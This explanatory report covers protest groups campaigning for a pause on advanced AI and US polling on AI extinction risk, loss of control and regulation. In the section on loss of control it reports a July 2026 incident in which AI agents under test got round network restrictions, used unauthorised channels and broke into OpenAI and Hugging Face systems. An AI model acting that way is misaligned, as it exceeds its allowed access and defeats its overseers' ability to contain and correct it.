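# Public opinion on AI risk and news coverage of protests against AI companies

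## Who is protesting against AI companies, and what do they want?

Since 2023, small numbers of people have marched, fasted and blocked doors outside the offices of OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), mostly in San Francisco and London. Most organisers want a pause in training AI models more capable than today's. Other protesters are concerned about jobs, pensions, war or electricity bills. A much larger movement of local groups opposes the building of data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on.

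The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, circulated an open letter calling for a six-month halt to AI training. The companies continued training. In October 2025, the institute petitioned for a ban on research towards "superintelligence", AI that outperforms the best human minds. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) listed Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon among hundreds of signatories. The street protests had much the same aims but involved fewer and less famous people.

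### Loss of control and the AI race

Campaigners want a pause because they fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. An incident in July 2026 shows on a small scale how this might begin. According to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got round network restrictions during internal testing, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI moved to contain the agents. The campaigners worry that a more capable system could be impossible to contain, and many of them think the result could be human extinction. They use "existential risk" to mean extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

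The AI race is the competition between companies, or between the United States and China, to build more capable AI first. Suppose a laboratory wants six more months to test a model but expects a rival to release a similar one next month. It releases early, and so does the rival, though both would have preferred to wait. Protest organisers think AI companies face this problem. "The problem is they can't stop the race, unless other people stop," the activist Michaël Trazzi told a San Francisco crowd in July 2026, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026).

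### The groups and their demands

PauseAI is the oldest of the street protest groups. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in 2023, and it has grown into a network of national and local organisations. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* names Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, as its US leader and Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, as its British leader. PauseAI asks for a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems", and it keeps its protests legal. Its supporters dislike the label "anti-AI", and many call themselves techno-optimists who object to one line of development.

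PauseAI's rule against breaking the law caused a split. According to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and shared an interest in civil resistance, which the group does not allow. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, a group for illegal but nonviolent direct action. Reichstadter had already protested for other causes. In 2022 he fasted for two weeks over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. In February 2025 police arrested him and two other Stop AI protesters after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

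PauseAI and Stop AI also differ in their goals. PauseAI wants a halt that could end once the technology is safe. In its publicity for a July 2025 rally, Stop AI called on the US government to shut down OpenAI and permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI). Both groups reject violence. Stop AI denounced one of its senior members in November 2025 after he allegedly renounced nonviolence. This was some months before the attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

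Stop the AI Race, which Trazzi leads, has one demand. It wants the head of every major AI laboratory to promise publicly to pause the development of frontier models, the most capable ones, "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". This condition addresses the objection that a company pausing alone would fall behind, because a company does not have to pause until its rivals have made the same promise. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, came close to agreeing in January 2026, when a Bloomberg journalist raised a collective pause with him and he replied "I think so". The group's website cites the exchange.

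In July the group also called for an international agreement that would bind Chinese developers. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reports that existing systems would stay in use under the agreement, while researchers would turn to narrower applications and to safety. Such an agreement would be hard to make credible. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* notes that training a model requires only data centres with suitable hardware and leaves little for an outsider to see. Each party would therefore need some way to check on the others.

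Since September 2026, a narrower demand has become prominent: a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own, more capable successors. In March, Trazzi was already justifying a pause by the danger of AI "that can automate AI research, and that can self improve", as quoted in Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. The demand now has its own campaign, Ban RSI, and recruits from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told reporters that the company should lobby governments and coordinate with its competitors to secure a complete ban, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. He thinks Anthropic might achieve recursive self-improvement by 2027.

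How much such a ban would forbid depends on its wording. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and a founder of modern AI, wants to outlaw fully autonomous self-improvement. BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have not reached that point, though their models already help to build the next ones. Bengio's ban would stop little of what the companies say they do today. Elliot Callender, who began a hunger strike outside Anthropic in late November, wants more than Bengio does. He says the company already practises recursive self-improvement and should stop, and instead spend its money lobbying for a treaty between two powers.

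Pull the Plug, a British group, joined PauseAI in the London march of February 2026. ControlAI, founded in 2023, lobbies legislators and holds no demonstrations. It persuaded British MPs and peers to sign a statement on extinction risk. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists launched Irreplaceable in August 2026. The group wants a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress can set rules first, as KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) explains.

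### The main protests

- **May 2023:** PauseAI holds its first protest, outside Microsoft's office in Brussels.
- **September 2025:** Reichstadter fasts for 30 days outside Anthropic in San Francisco, and Trazzi starts a fast outside Google DeepMind in London.
- **February 2026:** More than 300 people march in London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta.
- **March 2026:** Nearly 200 people march in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.
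- **11 July 2026:** Several hundred people march past OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in San Francisco.
- **17 September 2026:** Dozens march from OpenAI to San Francisco's City Hall and ask the mayor to declare an AI state of emergency.
- **20 October 2026:** Irreplaceable holds "Freeze AI" rallies in 50 US cities and college campuses.
- **19 November 2026:** Protesters gather in San Francisco and New York on the day Anthropic goes public, that is, first sells its shares on the stock exchange.
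- **Late November 2026:** PauseAI leads hundreds of people through London, and Callender begins his hunger strike.

All the turnout figures are rough. For the July march, Financial Express reported about 400 people, while Hindustan Times, relying on the San Francisco Chronicle, reported over 200. On 19 November, UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, a summary of a Guardian report, reported about three dozen people outside Anthropic's headquarters by 11 a.m., while IBTimes UK reported more than 100. Both can be right if the crowd grew during the day. Attendance in San Francisco has not risen steadily. The September march was smaller than July's, although it came after a summer of alarming incidents. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people that morning, and KQED found a similar number at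 the October rally outside OpenAI. The biggest marches of this kind have drawn hundreds of people.

### Other grievances, and the fight over data centres

Some protesters fear that AI will cause human extinction, while others have quite different complaints. On 19 November, protests in two cities had the same target but different concerns. In San Francisco, speakers wanted to ban recursive self-improvement, and Stop AI members blocked Anthropic's entrance until police arrested about four of them. In New York, a few dozen people outside the Nasdaq exchange talked about retirement money. Jose Gonzalez of New York Communities for Change, an anti-poverty group, compared the AI boom with the run-up to the 2008 financial crash. He works with many teachers, bus drivers and sanitation workers whose $326 billion pension fund will inevitably have to hold Anthropic shares, according to Mother Jones'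 *This is familiar territory* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Stop the Tech Oligarchs'* reported that one of the people police arrested in New York wanted a freeze on "reckless AI development" and no bailout when the bubble bursts. This protester's call for a freeze was mostly about economic power.

Some protesters also object to military use of AI. Some of the New York flags called for an end to war and to ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. In the best-known success against military use, protests by Google's employees ended the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) mentions those protests in a study of 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those who build or deploy AI. The study found that outcomes depended partly on how tangible a harm was and how easily the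 people affected could attribute it to someone. Both factors make it harder to campaign about extinction, because nobody has suffered it yet and so nobody can sue or file a complaint as an injured party. A worker who has lost a job or a neighbour with a higher electricity bill, by contrast, has both a harm and someone to blame.

A single protest can also combine several concerns. Marchers in July complained of rents, job cuts and environmental harm as well as existential risk. KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026) reports that two days before the IPO, Stop AI members stood outside Anthropic's headquarters and sang that people would "kiss our privacy goodbye" unless they stopped the race. A head count at such an event therefore doesn't measure how many protesters fear extinction.

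Local opposition to data centres is far larger than any of this. In its latest count, for April to June 2026, the research group Data Center Watch found 843 opposition groups, with at least one in every US state except Hawaii. In those three months they blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Over a single weekend in July, opponents staged 142 protests in 42 states.

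The movement has grown unevenly. The number of groups jumped from 396 to 833 between the end of 2025 and March 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026), but barely changed in the spring. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports 75 disrupted projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter, and the value of disrupted projects then fell by almost half. Opponents still kept winning in local politics. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) reports that 40 moratoriums on data centres passed across the country on election day in November. European campaigners also recently coordinated protests in 15 countries over two days, according to NPR's *How the movement against data centers has gone global* (2026).

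The number of groups doesn't show how many people are involved, but one case gives a sense of scale. In February more than 300 residents of New Brunswick, New Jersey, attended a council meeting about one fairly small data centre, and the council voted unanimously to cancel the project. About as many people marched through London that month to demand a worldwide pause in AI. Industry figures have suggested that outside money funds such local opposition, and a developer in Utah claimed that his opponents came by bus. But Totoni and colleagues, drawing on interviews with 25 participants in four states, found that many had never before tried to influence local government and had built their networks from scratch. Their sample is small and one of the three writers is a community organiser, so their findings don't settle who funds opposition elsewhere.

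Members of the 843 groups mostly object to data centres' use of land, water and electricity, and to their noise, so it would be a mistake to count the groups as part of the campaign for a pause. Pause campaigners may welcome a moratorium on data centres partly because it might slow AI development, but a town councillor can vote for one without having a view on superintelligence.

### Three terms from research on the news

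Most people hear about groups this small only through the news, so the groups' influence depends largely on how coverage affects its audience. Media researchers use three terms for these effects.

A *frame* is the angle of a story, meaning what it includes and stresses, and so what it presents as the problem, the cause and the remedy. Two reports on protesters blocking a doorway can both be accurate but have different frames. A report that opens with the police and the employees who could not get to their desks presents the protesters as the problem and arrest as the remedy, while one that opens with the demand for a treaty presents the AI race as the problem.

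*Agenda-setting* is the effect of news coverage on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. An example would be a month of reports on rogue AI agents that led more viewers to name AI among the country's main problems but didn't change the level of support for a pause.

*Salience* is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. A voter may tell a pollster that she is very worried about AI but choose a candidate based on housing prices. Her concern is real, but its salience is low, so a politician can ignore it without losing her vote.

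## How worried is the public that AI will escape human control?

Between about a quarter and almost three quarters of Americans tell pollsters that AI could threaten or end the human race, depending on the question. About half fear that AI will take control of people. But Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. When a magazine asked voters for their top two issues around the start of June 2026, only 6% listed AI.

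### Human survival

The highest recent figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026. In that poll, 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat). Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Two weeks later, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked a stricter question, one of several about possible consequences of AI's growth, and got less than half that figure. One third of adults saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carries ABC's report. This result deserves more weight than most because Ipsos used a probability sample. It draws its panel at random from the population, so it can calculate the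 sampling error, here about 2 percentage points either way. Many online polls instead use opt-in panels, made up of volunteers, and weight the answers so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age, education and past vote.

Politico commissioned a poll in mid-September, while warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the news. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added the three groups together to get 63%, the figure in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also reported a majority. That majority depends on including the people who chose "moderate". Without them, the total is 37%,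 close to the ABC result.

In the spring, the polling company YouGov (2026) asked members of its opt-in panel how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 45% were concerned (18% very and 27% somewhat), 38% were unconcerned, and the rest were unsure. A few weeks earlier, YouGov had asked almost the same question about "a technology", without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. The four-point gap is within the two polls' sampling error. Perhaps people who hear "technology" in such a question already think of AI, or perhaps these polls partly measure a general unease about technology.

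The lowest figure comes from The Argument, an American magazine. In its sample of registered voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll | Dates and sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October 2026; 2,545 adults (some questions went to half of them) | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |
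| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; adults nationwide | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico/Public First, in Blaze Media | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults | Risk of AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
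| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026; 1,099 adult citizens | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | 18 February–1 March 2026; 2,177 adult citizens | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |

### Loss of control

People may fear that AI threatens human survival without fearing that it will escape human control. They may, for example, expect terrorists to use it to design a plague. A second question in the Quinnipiac poll suggests that many people's fear is of this sort. Asked which was the greater concern, 52% of adults chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Even if everyone in that 33% was among the 73% who feared for human survival, that leaves 40% of adults who feared for it without putting autonomous agents first. The 73% figure is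 therefore a poor measure of how many people share the protesters' view of the danger.

The 33% figure, by contrast, understates this worry, because people had to pick one answer and some of those who picked human misuse may fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll from the same month in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models for harm.

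Fox News asked the question closest to the protesters' fear: how concerned registered voters were that AI would eventually take control of humans. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52% were extremely or very concerned, while 47% were not very concerned or not at all concerned. The pollsters picked their 1,004 voters at random from a national voter file, so this too is a probability sample, with a sampling error of 3 points. They finished interviewing on 2 March 2026, more than four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the incident that campaigners now cite.

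Larger majorities worry about a milder loss of control, in which people hand their decisions over to machines. In YouGov's April survey, 57% were very concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making" and 23% were somewhat concerned. In the ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a similar attitude in March when it asked about medical scans. Even if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a person, 81% would prefer to rely on both together, and 3% on the AI alone.

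People could give any of these answers without having in mind an AI that resists correction. A hospital that lets software order its waiting list has given up some oversight, but its managers can still take the decision back. Campaigners for a pause fear a situation in which nobody could take such decisions back. A poll on "oversight" or "decisions" will count many people who have never considered that possibility, so campaigners can't claim all of them as supporters.

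### Where it ranks among other worries

Extinction ranked last among the five AI risks for which ABC reported figures, with 33% of respondents seeing a high risk of it. By comparison, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that many jobs would disappear, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% that economic inequality would grow. But respondents were judging how great each risk was, and they may have been thinking mainly of its likelihood. Someone who thinks hacking is almost certain and extinction is improbable could still consider extinction more urgent to prevent.

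In YouGov's April survey, far more people were very concerned about the decline of human oversight than about human extinction. The survey covered 15 possible results of AI and showed each respondent 10 of them. The decline of human oversight ranked second, behind deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio), which 63% were very concerned about. It ranked ahead of political propaganda (56%), the erosion of privacy (54%) and the replacement of human jobs (45%). The lowest-ranked concern was that AI will reinforce society's biases, which 37% were very concerned about. YouGov asked separately about the end of the human race, and 18% were very concerned, about half the share for the lowest-ranked concern on the list.

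Disinformation and jobs were already near the top of public concerns about AI in August 2025, when Reuters and Ipsos polled more than 4,400 adults. According to Futurism, 77% were concerned about political chaos, such as rivals of the United States spreading AI-made disinformation, and 61% about the electricity that AI uses. BusinessWorld reports that 71% were concerned that AI would be "putting too many people out of work permanently". Futurism adds that 67% believed AI would have consequences beyond our control, which is vague enough to cover mass unemployment as well as loss of control over AI itself.

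People also rank AI fairly low among possible causes of human extinction. In the same month, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to choose up to three causes they thought most likely. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and a meteor or asteroid (22%). Robots or AI came fifth with 16%. The three-choice limit lowers the percentage for any cause that people consider plausible but not among the most likely. In an earlier YouGov survey, which covered nine causes, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 67% for world war.

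In The Argument's poll, one quarter of all voters thought that AI was likely to make humanity extinct but did not list it among their top two issues. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely. This does not show that they "don't care", the phrase in Jain's headline, because a voter who can list only two issues may care a good deal about a third, or may doubt that any politician can do anything about it.

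People who see AI mainly as a danger to society, rather than to themselves, may not base their votes on it, which could explain some of the gap. In YouGov's April survey, 61% expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. ABC found that 57% thought AI was bad for society, while Americans split almost evenly on whether it was good or bad for them personally.

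The issue may have become more important to the public since The Argument's poll, which took place before the summer's incidents. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll, completed on 20 September, in which 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But people can follow a story without ranking its subject above the cost of living.

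### Who worries most

In 2023 this fear was, if anything, more common on the American right. That May, Reuters and Ipsos found that 61% of adults thought AI could threaten humanity's future. i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity's future at risk* puts the figure at 70% among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2020 and 60% among those who voted for Joe Biden. By autumn 2026 Democrats were more worried than Republicans. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. On a broader question, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

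Almost all of the change was among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

Statements by politicians are one possible cause. By October President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", and in September Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, had proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. But these statements can't be the whole explanation, because in February, before either of them, YouGov found more concern about technology ending the human race among Democrats (46%) than Republicans (37%). A Fox News poll at about the same time found the opposite on AI taking control of humans: 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters were highly concerned, compared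 with 52% of all voters. The wording may matter as much as the date. The word "control" could appeal to a suspicion of distant power that is common among conservatives, though neither poll tested that.

The parties also have a lot in common. In Politico's poll, 17% of voters on the right and 17% on the left thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk raises the totals to 61% on the right and 72% on the left. In the ABC poll, the parties were much further apart on economic inequality (66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk) than on extinction. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason, asked about 16 AI worries and found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern. Its model explained only 8% of the variation between people. Being a woman and being spiritual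 were the only traits with noticeable predictive power, and their effects were very modest.

Polls differ on whether younger or older people are more negative about AI. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI's effect on society bad, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In August 2025, 21% of adults under 30 named AI among the most likely causes of extinction, compared with 11% of those 65 and over. But when YouGov let people choose words for their feelings about AI in April 2026, 53% of the oldest group and 39% of the youngest chose "concerned".

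People who know AI better seem no less afraid of it. In YouGov's earlier survey on causes of extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a similar gap in late 2024, with 36% of respondents concerned overall and 49% among those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Familiarity may not cause the worry, since frequent users may also read more news about AI, and people are poor judges of their own knowledge. Still, these figures are evidence against the idea that people fear AI simply because it is unfamiliar.

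### How concern has changed since 2021

The best long-running survey series comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021, while only 9% were more excited.

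Percentage of US adults more concerned than excited:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The open letter calling for a six-month halt and PauseAI's first protest came in the same period. A change in the question's wording can't explain the jump. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that its 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, but the 2022 survey already used the current wording and got almost the same result.

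The overall share of adults who tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed within two points since 2023, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. Concern among adults under 30 rose by 16 points in two years, and in 2026 it reached a majority for the first time. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell by 12 points between 2023 and 2026. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes toward AI worsened this year after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. Worry about jobs may explain much of this. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. A 22-year-old who can't find a first job could be "more concerned than excited" without fearing that AI will escape human control, so the Pew trend is weak evidence about that fear.

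Pew's latest survey also ended on 28 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The polls since then show only small shifts in general opinion. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. In that month's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society. This was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, but only three points higher than in August, a change that could be due to chance with 1,277 respondents.

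Fear of extinction seems to have grown more than general unease. MarketingProfs reported it at 36% for late 2024, and YouGov found 45% in April 2026 on an almost identical question. Each sample had about 1,100 people, and sampling error alone would not usually produce a nine-point difference. Much of this growth came before the summer of 2026, so that summer's incidents can't have caused all of it.

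### Other countries

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry is rising in Britain too. It appeared in September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI's risks. But "impact" is broad, and worried Britons may be thinking of jobs or deepfakes rather than loss of human control.

Researchers have studied fear of losing control of AI much less than attitudes to AI in hospitals, schools and policing. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes from 2011 to early 2025 and found that almost none of the empirical work covered artificial general intelligence. The United States was the subject of 28.3% of the studies, ahead of Germany (9.6%), the United Kingdom (9.2%), China (8.4%) and Japan (6%). Only about one in ten compared several countries, and such comparisons are needed to learn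 whether Europeans or Asians share the American pattern.

Public worry probably differs between countries. Biały and colleagues found that people who trust their regulators, hospitals or government tend to extend that trust to the AI systems these institutions use. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a country where people trust companies and regulators more, the same news about runaway agents might cause less alarm.

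## What does the public want done about the race to build more powerful AI?

Most Americans want companies to develop AI more slowly and to meet safety standards they don't set themselves. Far fewer want development to stop. Many would also like the United States to stay ahead of China, but only about a fifth of voters chose speed when a pollster asked them to weigh that aim against caution.

### The pace of development

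AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. It used a probability sample with a sampling error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

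Polls from earlier in the year gave similar results. YouGov (2026) asked its panel the question in early May and again at the end of the month. In January, Fox News (2026) asked 1,005 registered voters about the use of AI rather than its development. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) gives the exact percentages.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Democrats saying "too fast" | Republicans saying "too fast" |
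|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026, in Labow and Los Angeles Times | 64% | 27% | 8% | 76% | 54% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 71% | 66% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 77% | 68% |
| Fox News, 23–26 January 2026 (use of AI), in Draeger | 59% | 33% | 6% | – | – |

The share answering "too fast" fell from 71% to 65% in three weeks, but probably not because people changed their minds. The three answers add up to 100% in early May but only 88% at the end of the month, when about one person in eight chose none of them. Among those who did choose one, 74% said "too fast".

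Republicans may have become less likely to think AI development is moving too fast. About two thirds said so in the spring, compared with 54% in September, and President Trump argued against slowing down in the meantime. But the spring figures come from YouGov's opt-in panel and the September figure from a probability sample, so the difference in method could explain part of the gap.

In 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates caution. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. The hunger strikes, the larger marches and the incidents of summer 2026 came later, so they can't have created this majority.

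People who think AI development is moving too fast may want quite different remedies. In September the Quinnipiac University Poll offered adults four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Thirty per cent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose to slow down, so 77% wanted at least a slowdown. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no opinion.

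CBS News found even less support for a halt in the same month. Most people wanted slower development, and very few wanted a full stop. Quinnipiac asked about a halt that would end once someone had checked the systems, which is easier to accept than an indefinite one, and this may explain some of the difference.

Older and younger people both lean towards caution, but polls differ on which group is more cautious. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 91% of baby boomers wanted companies to go slowly with AI, compared with 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z, the youngest adults. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried about the pace than people over 60. That fits the rise in concern among young adults that Pew has recorded since 2024, but one poll is weak evidence that the age gap has reversed.

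### Rules, and who should write them

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave that rating to limiting environmental harm and to growing the economy, about half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China.

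Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, workers and innovation. Republicans cared more about the economy and China, and Democrats cared more about the environment. People rated each aim separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

Quinnipiac asked whether companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes while 9% said no. In the same poll, 91% thought it important that the United States establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important.

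*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll that made voters choose between two priorities for regulation. Protecting the public came first for 80%, and promoting innovation for 19%. Republicans (77%) were slightly less likely than Democrats (83%) to put protection first. The age gap was wider, with 66% of voters under 30 and 88% of those 65 and over choosing protection. Nearly eight in ten voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to act.

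Groups that campaign for regulation get similar results. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 76% of adults would require companies to prove their systems safe before releasing them to the public, with 12% against. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a poll in which voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to each of the other policies tested, and preferred every alternative to no regulation. Both groups have an interest in such findings, but Quinnipiac and Fox News don't campaign on AI and found majorities just as large, so sponsorship can't account for the results.

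One reason people want outside standards is that they distrust AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of these companies, 29% had "not so much", and only 3% trusted them a lot. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses in general a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024. In a late 2025 Demand Progress poll of likely voters, only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans believed that companies "adequately prioritize safety", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*.

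Americans have little more faith in the people who would regulate AI companies than in the companies themselves. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens, reported by the Miami Herald in spring 2026, nearly two thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Yet in the January Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate it properly. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and those with a preference split almost evenly. Two thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

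Voters also disagree about who should regulate AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 28% of voters wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. The industry came first even though few people trust its leaders, perhaps because some voters think that only engineers understand the technology, or meant that companies should answer for what they build. Politicians who promise "AI safety rules" may therefore lose some of their wide support when they say who will enforce them.

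### Support for a pause, in a survey by its advocates

The most detailed survey on stopping advanced AI comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt. The institute commissioned it around the time of its petition against superintelligence, and the research firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

Respondents read descriptions of two technologies. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that far exceed the best human performance in virtually all mental tasks, which is close to the meaning of "superintelligence" in the petition. Each description mentioned the benefits supporters expect and the risks critics fear.

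Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) classes 64% of adults as "not bought in" to superhuman AI. This group consists of the 30% of adults who thought nobody should ever develop it and the 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Another 16% were content for companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Slightly fewer adults, 56%, were not bought in to expert-level AI.

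The firm also asked people how much they supported various approaches to advanced AI. Nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Many people must have supported both, since the two figures total well over 100%. Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick one option, and far fewer picked a stop. It seems that most Americans will accept a pause when asked about it alone, but that many of them would accept a weaker measure instead.

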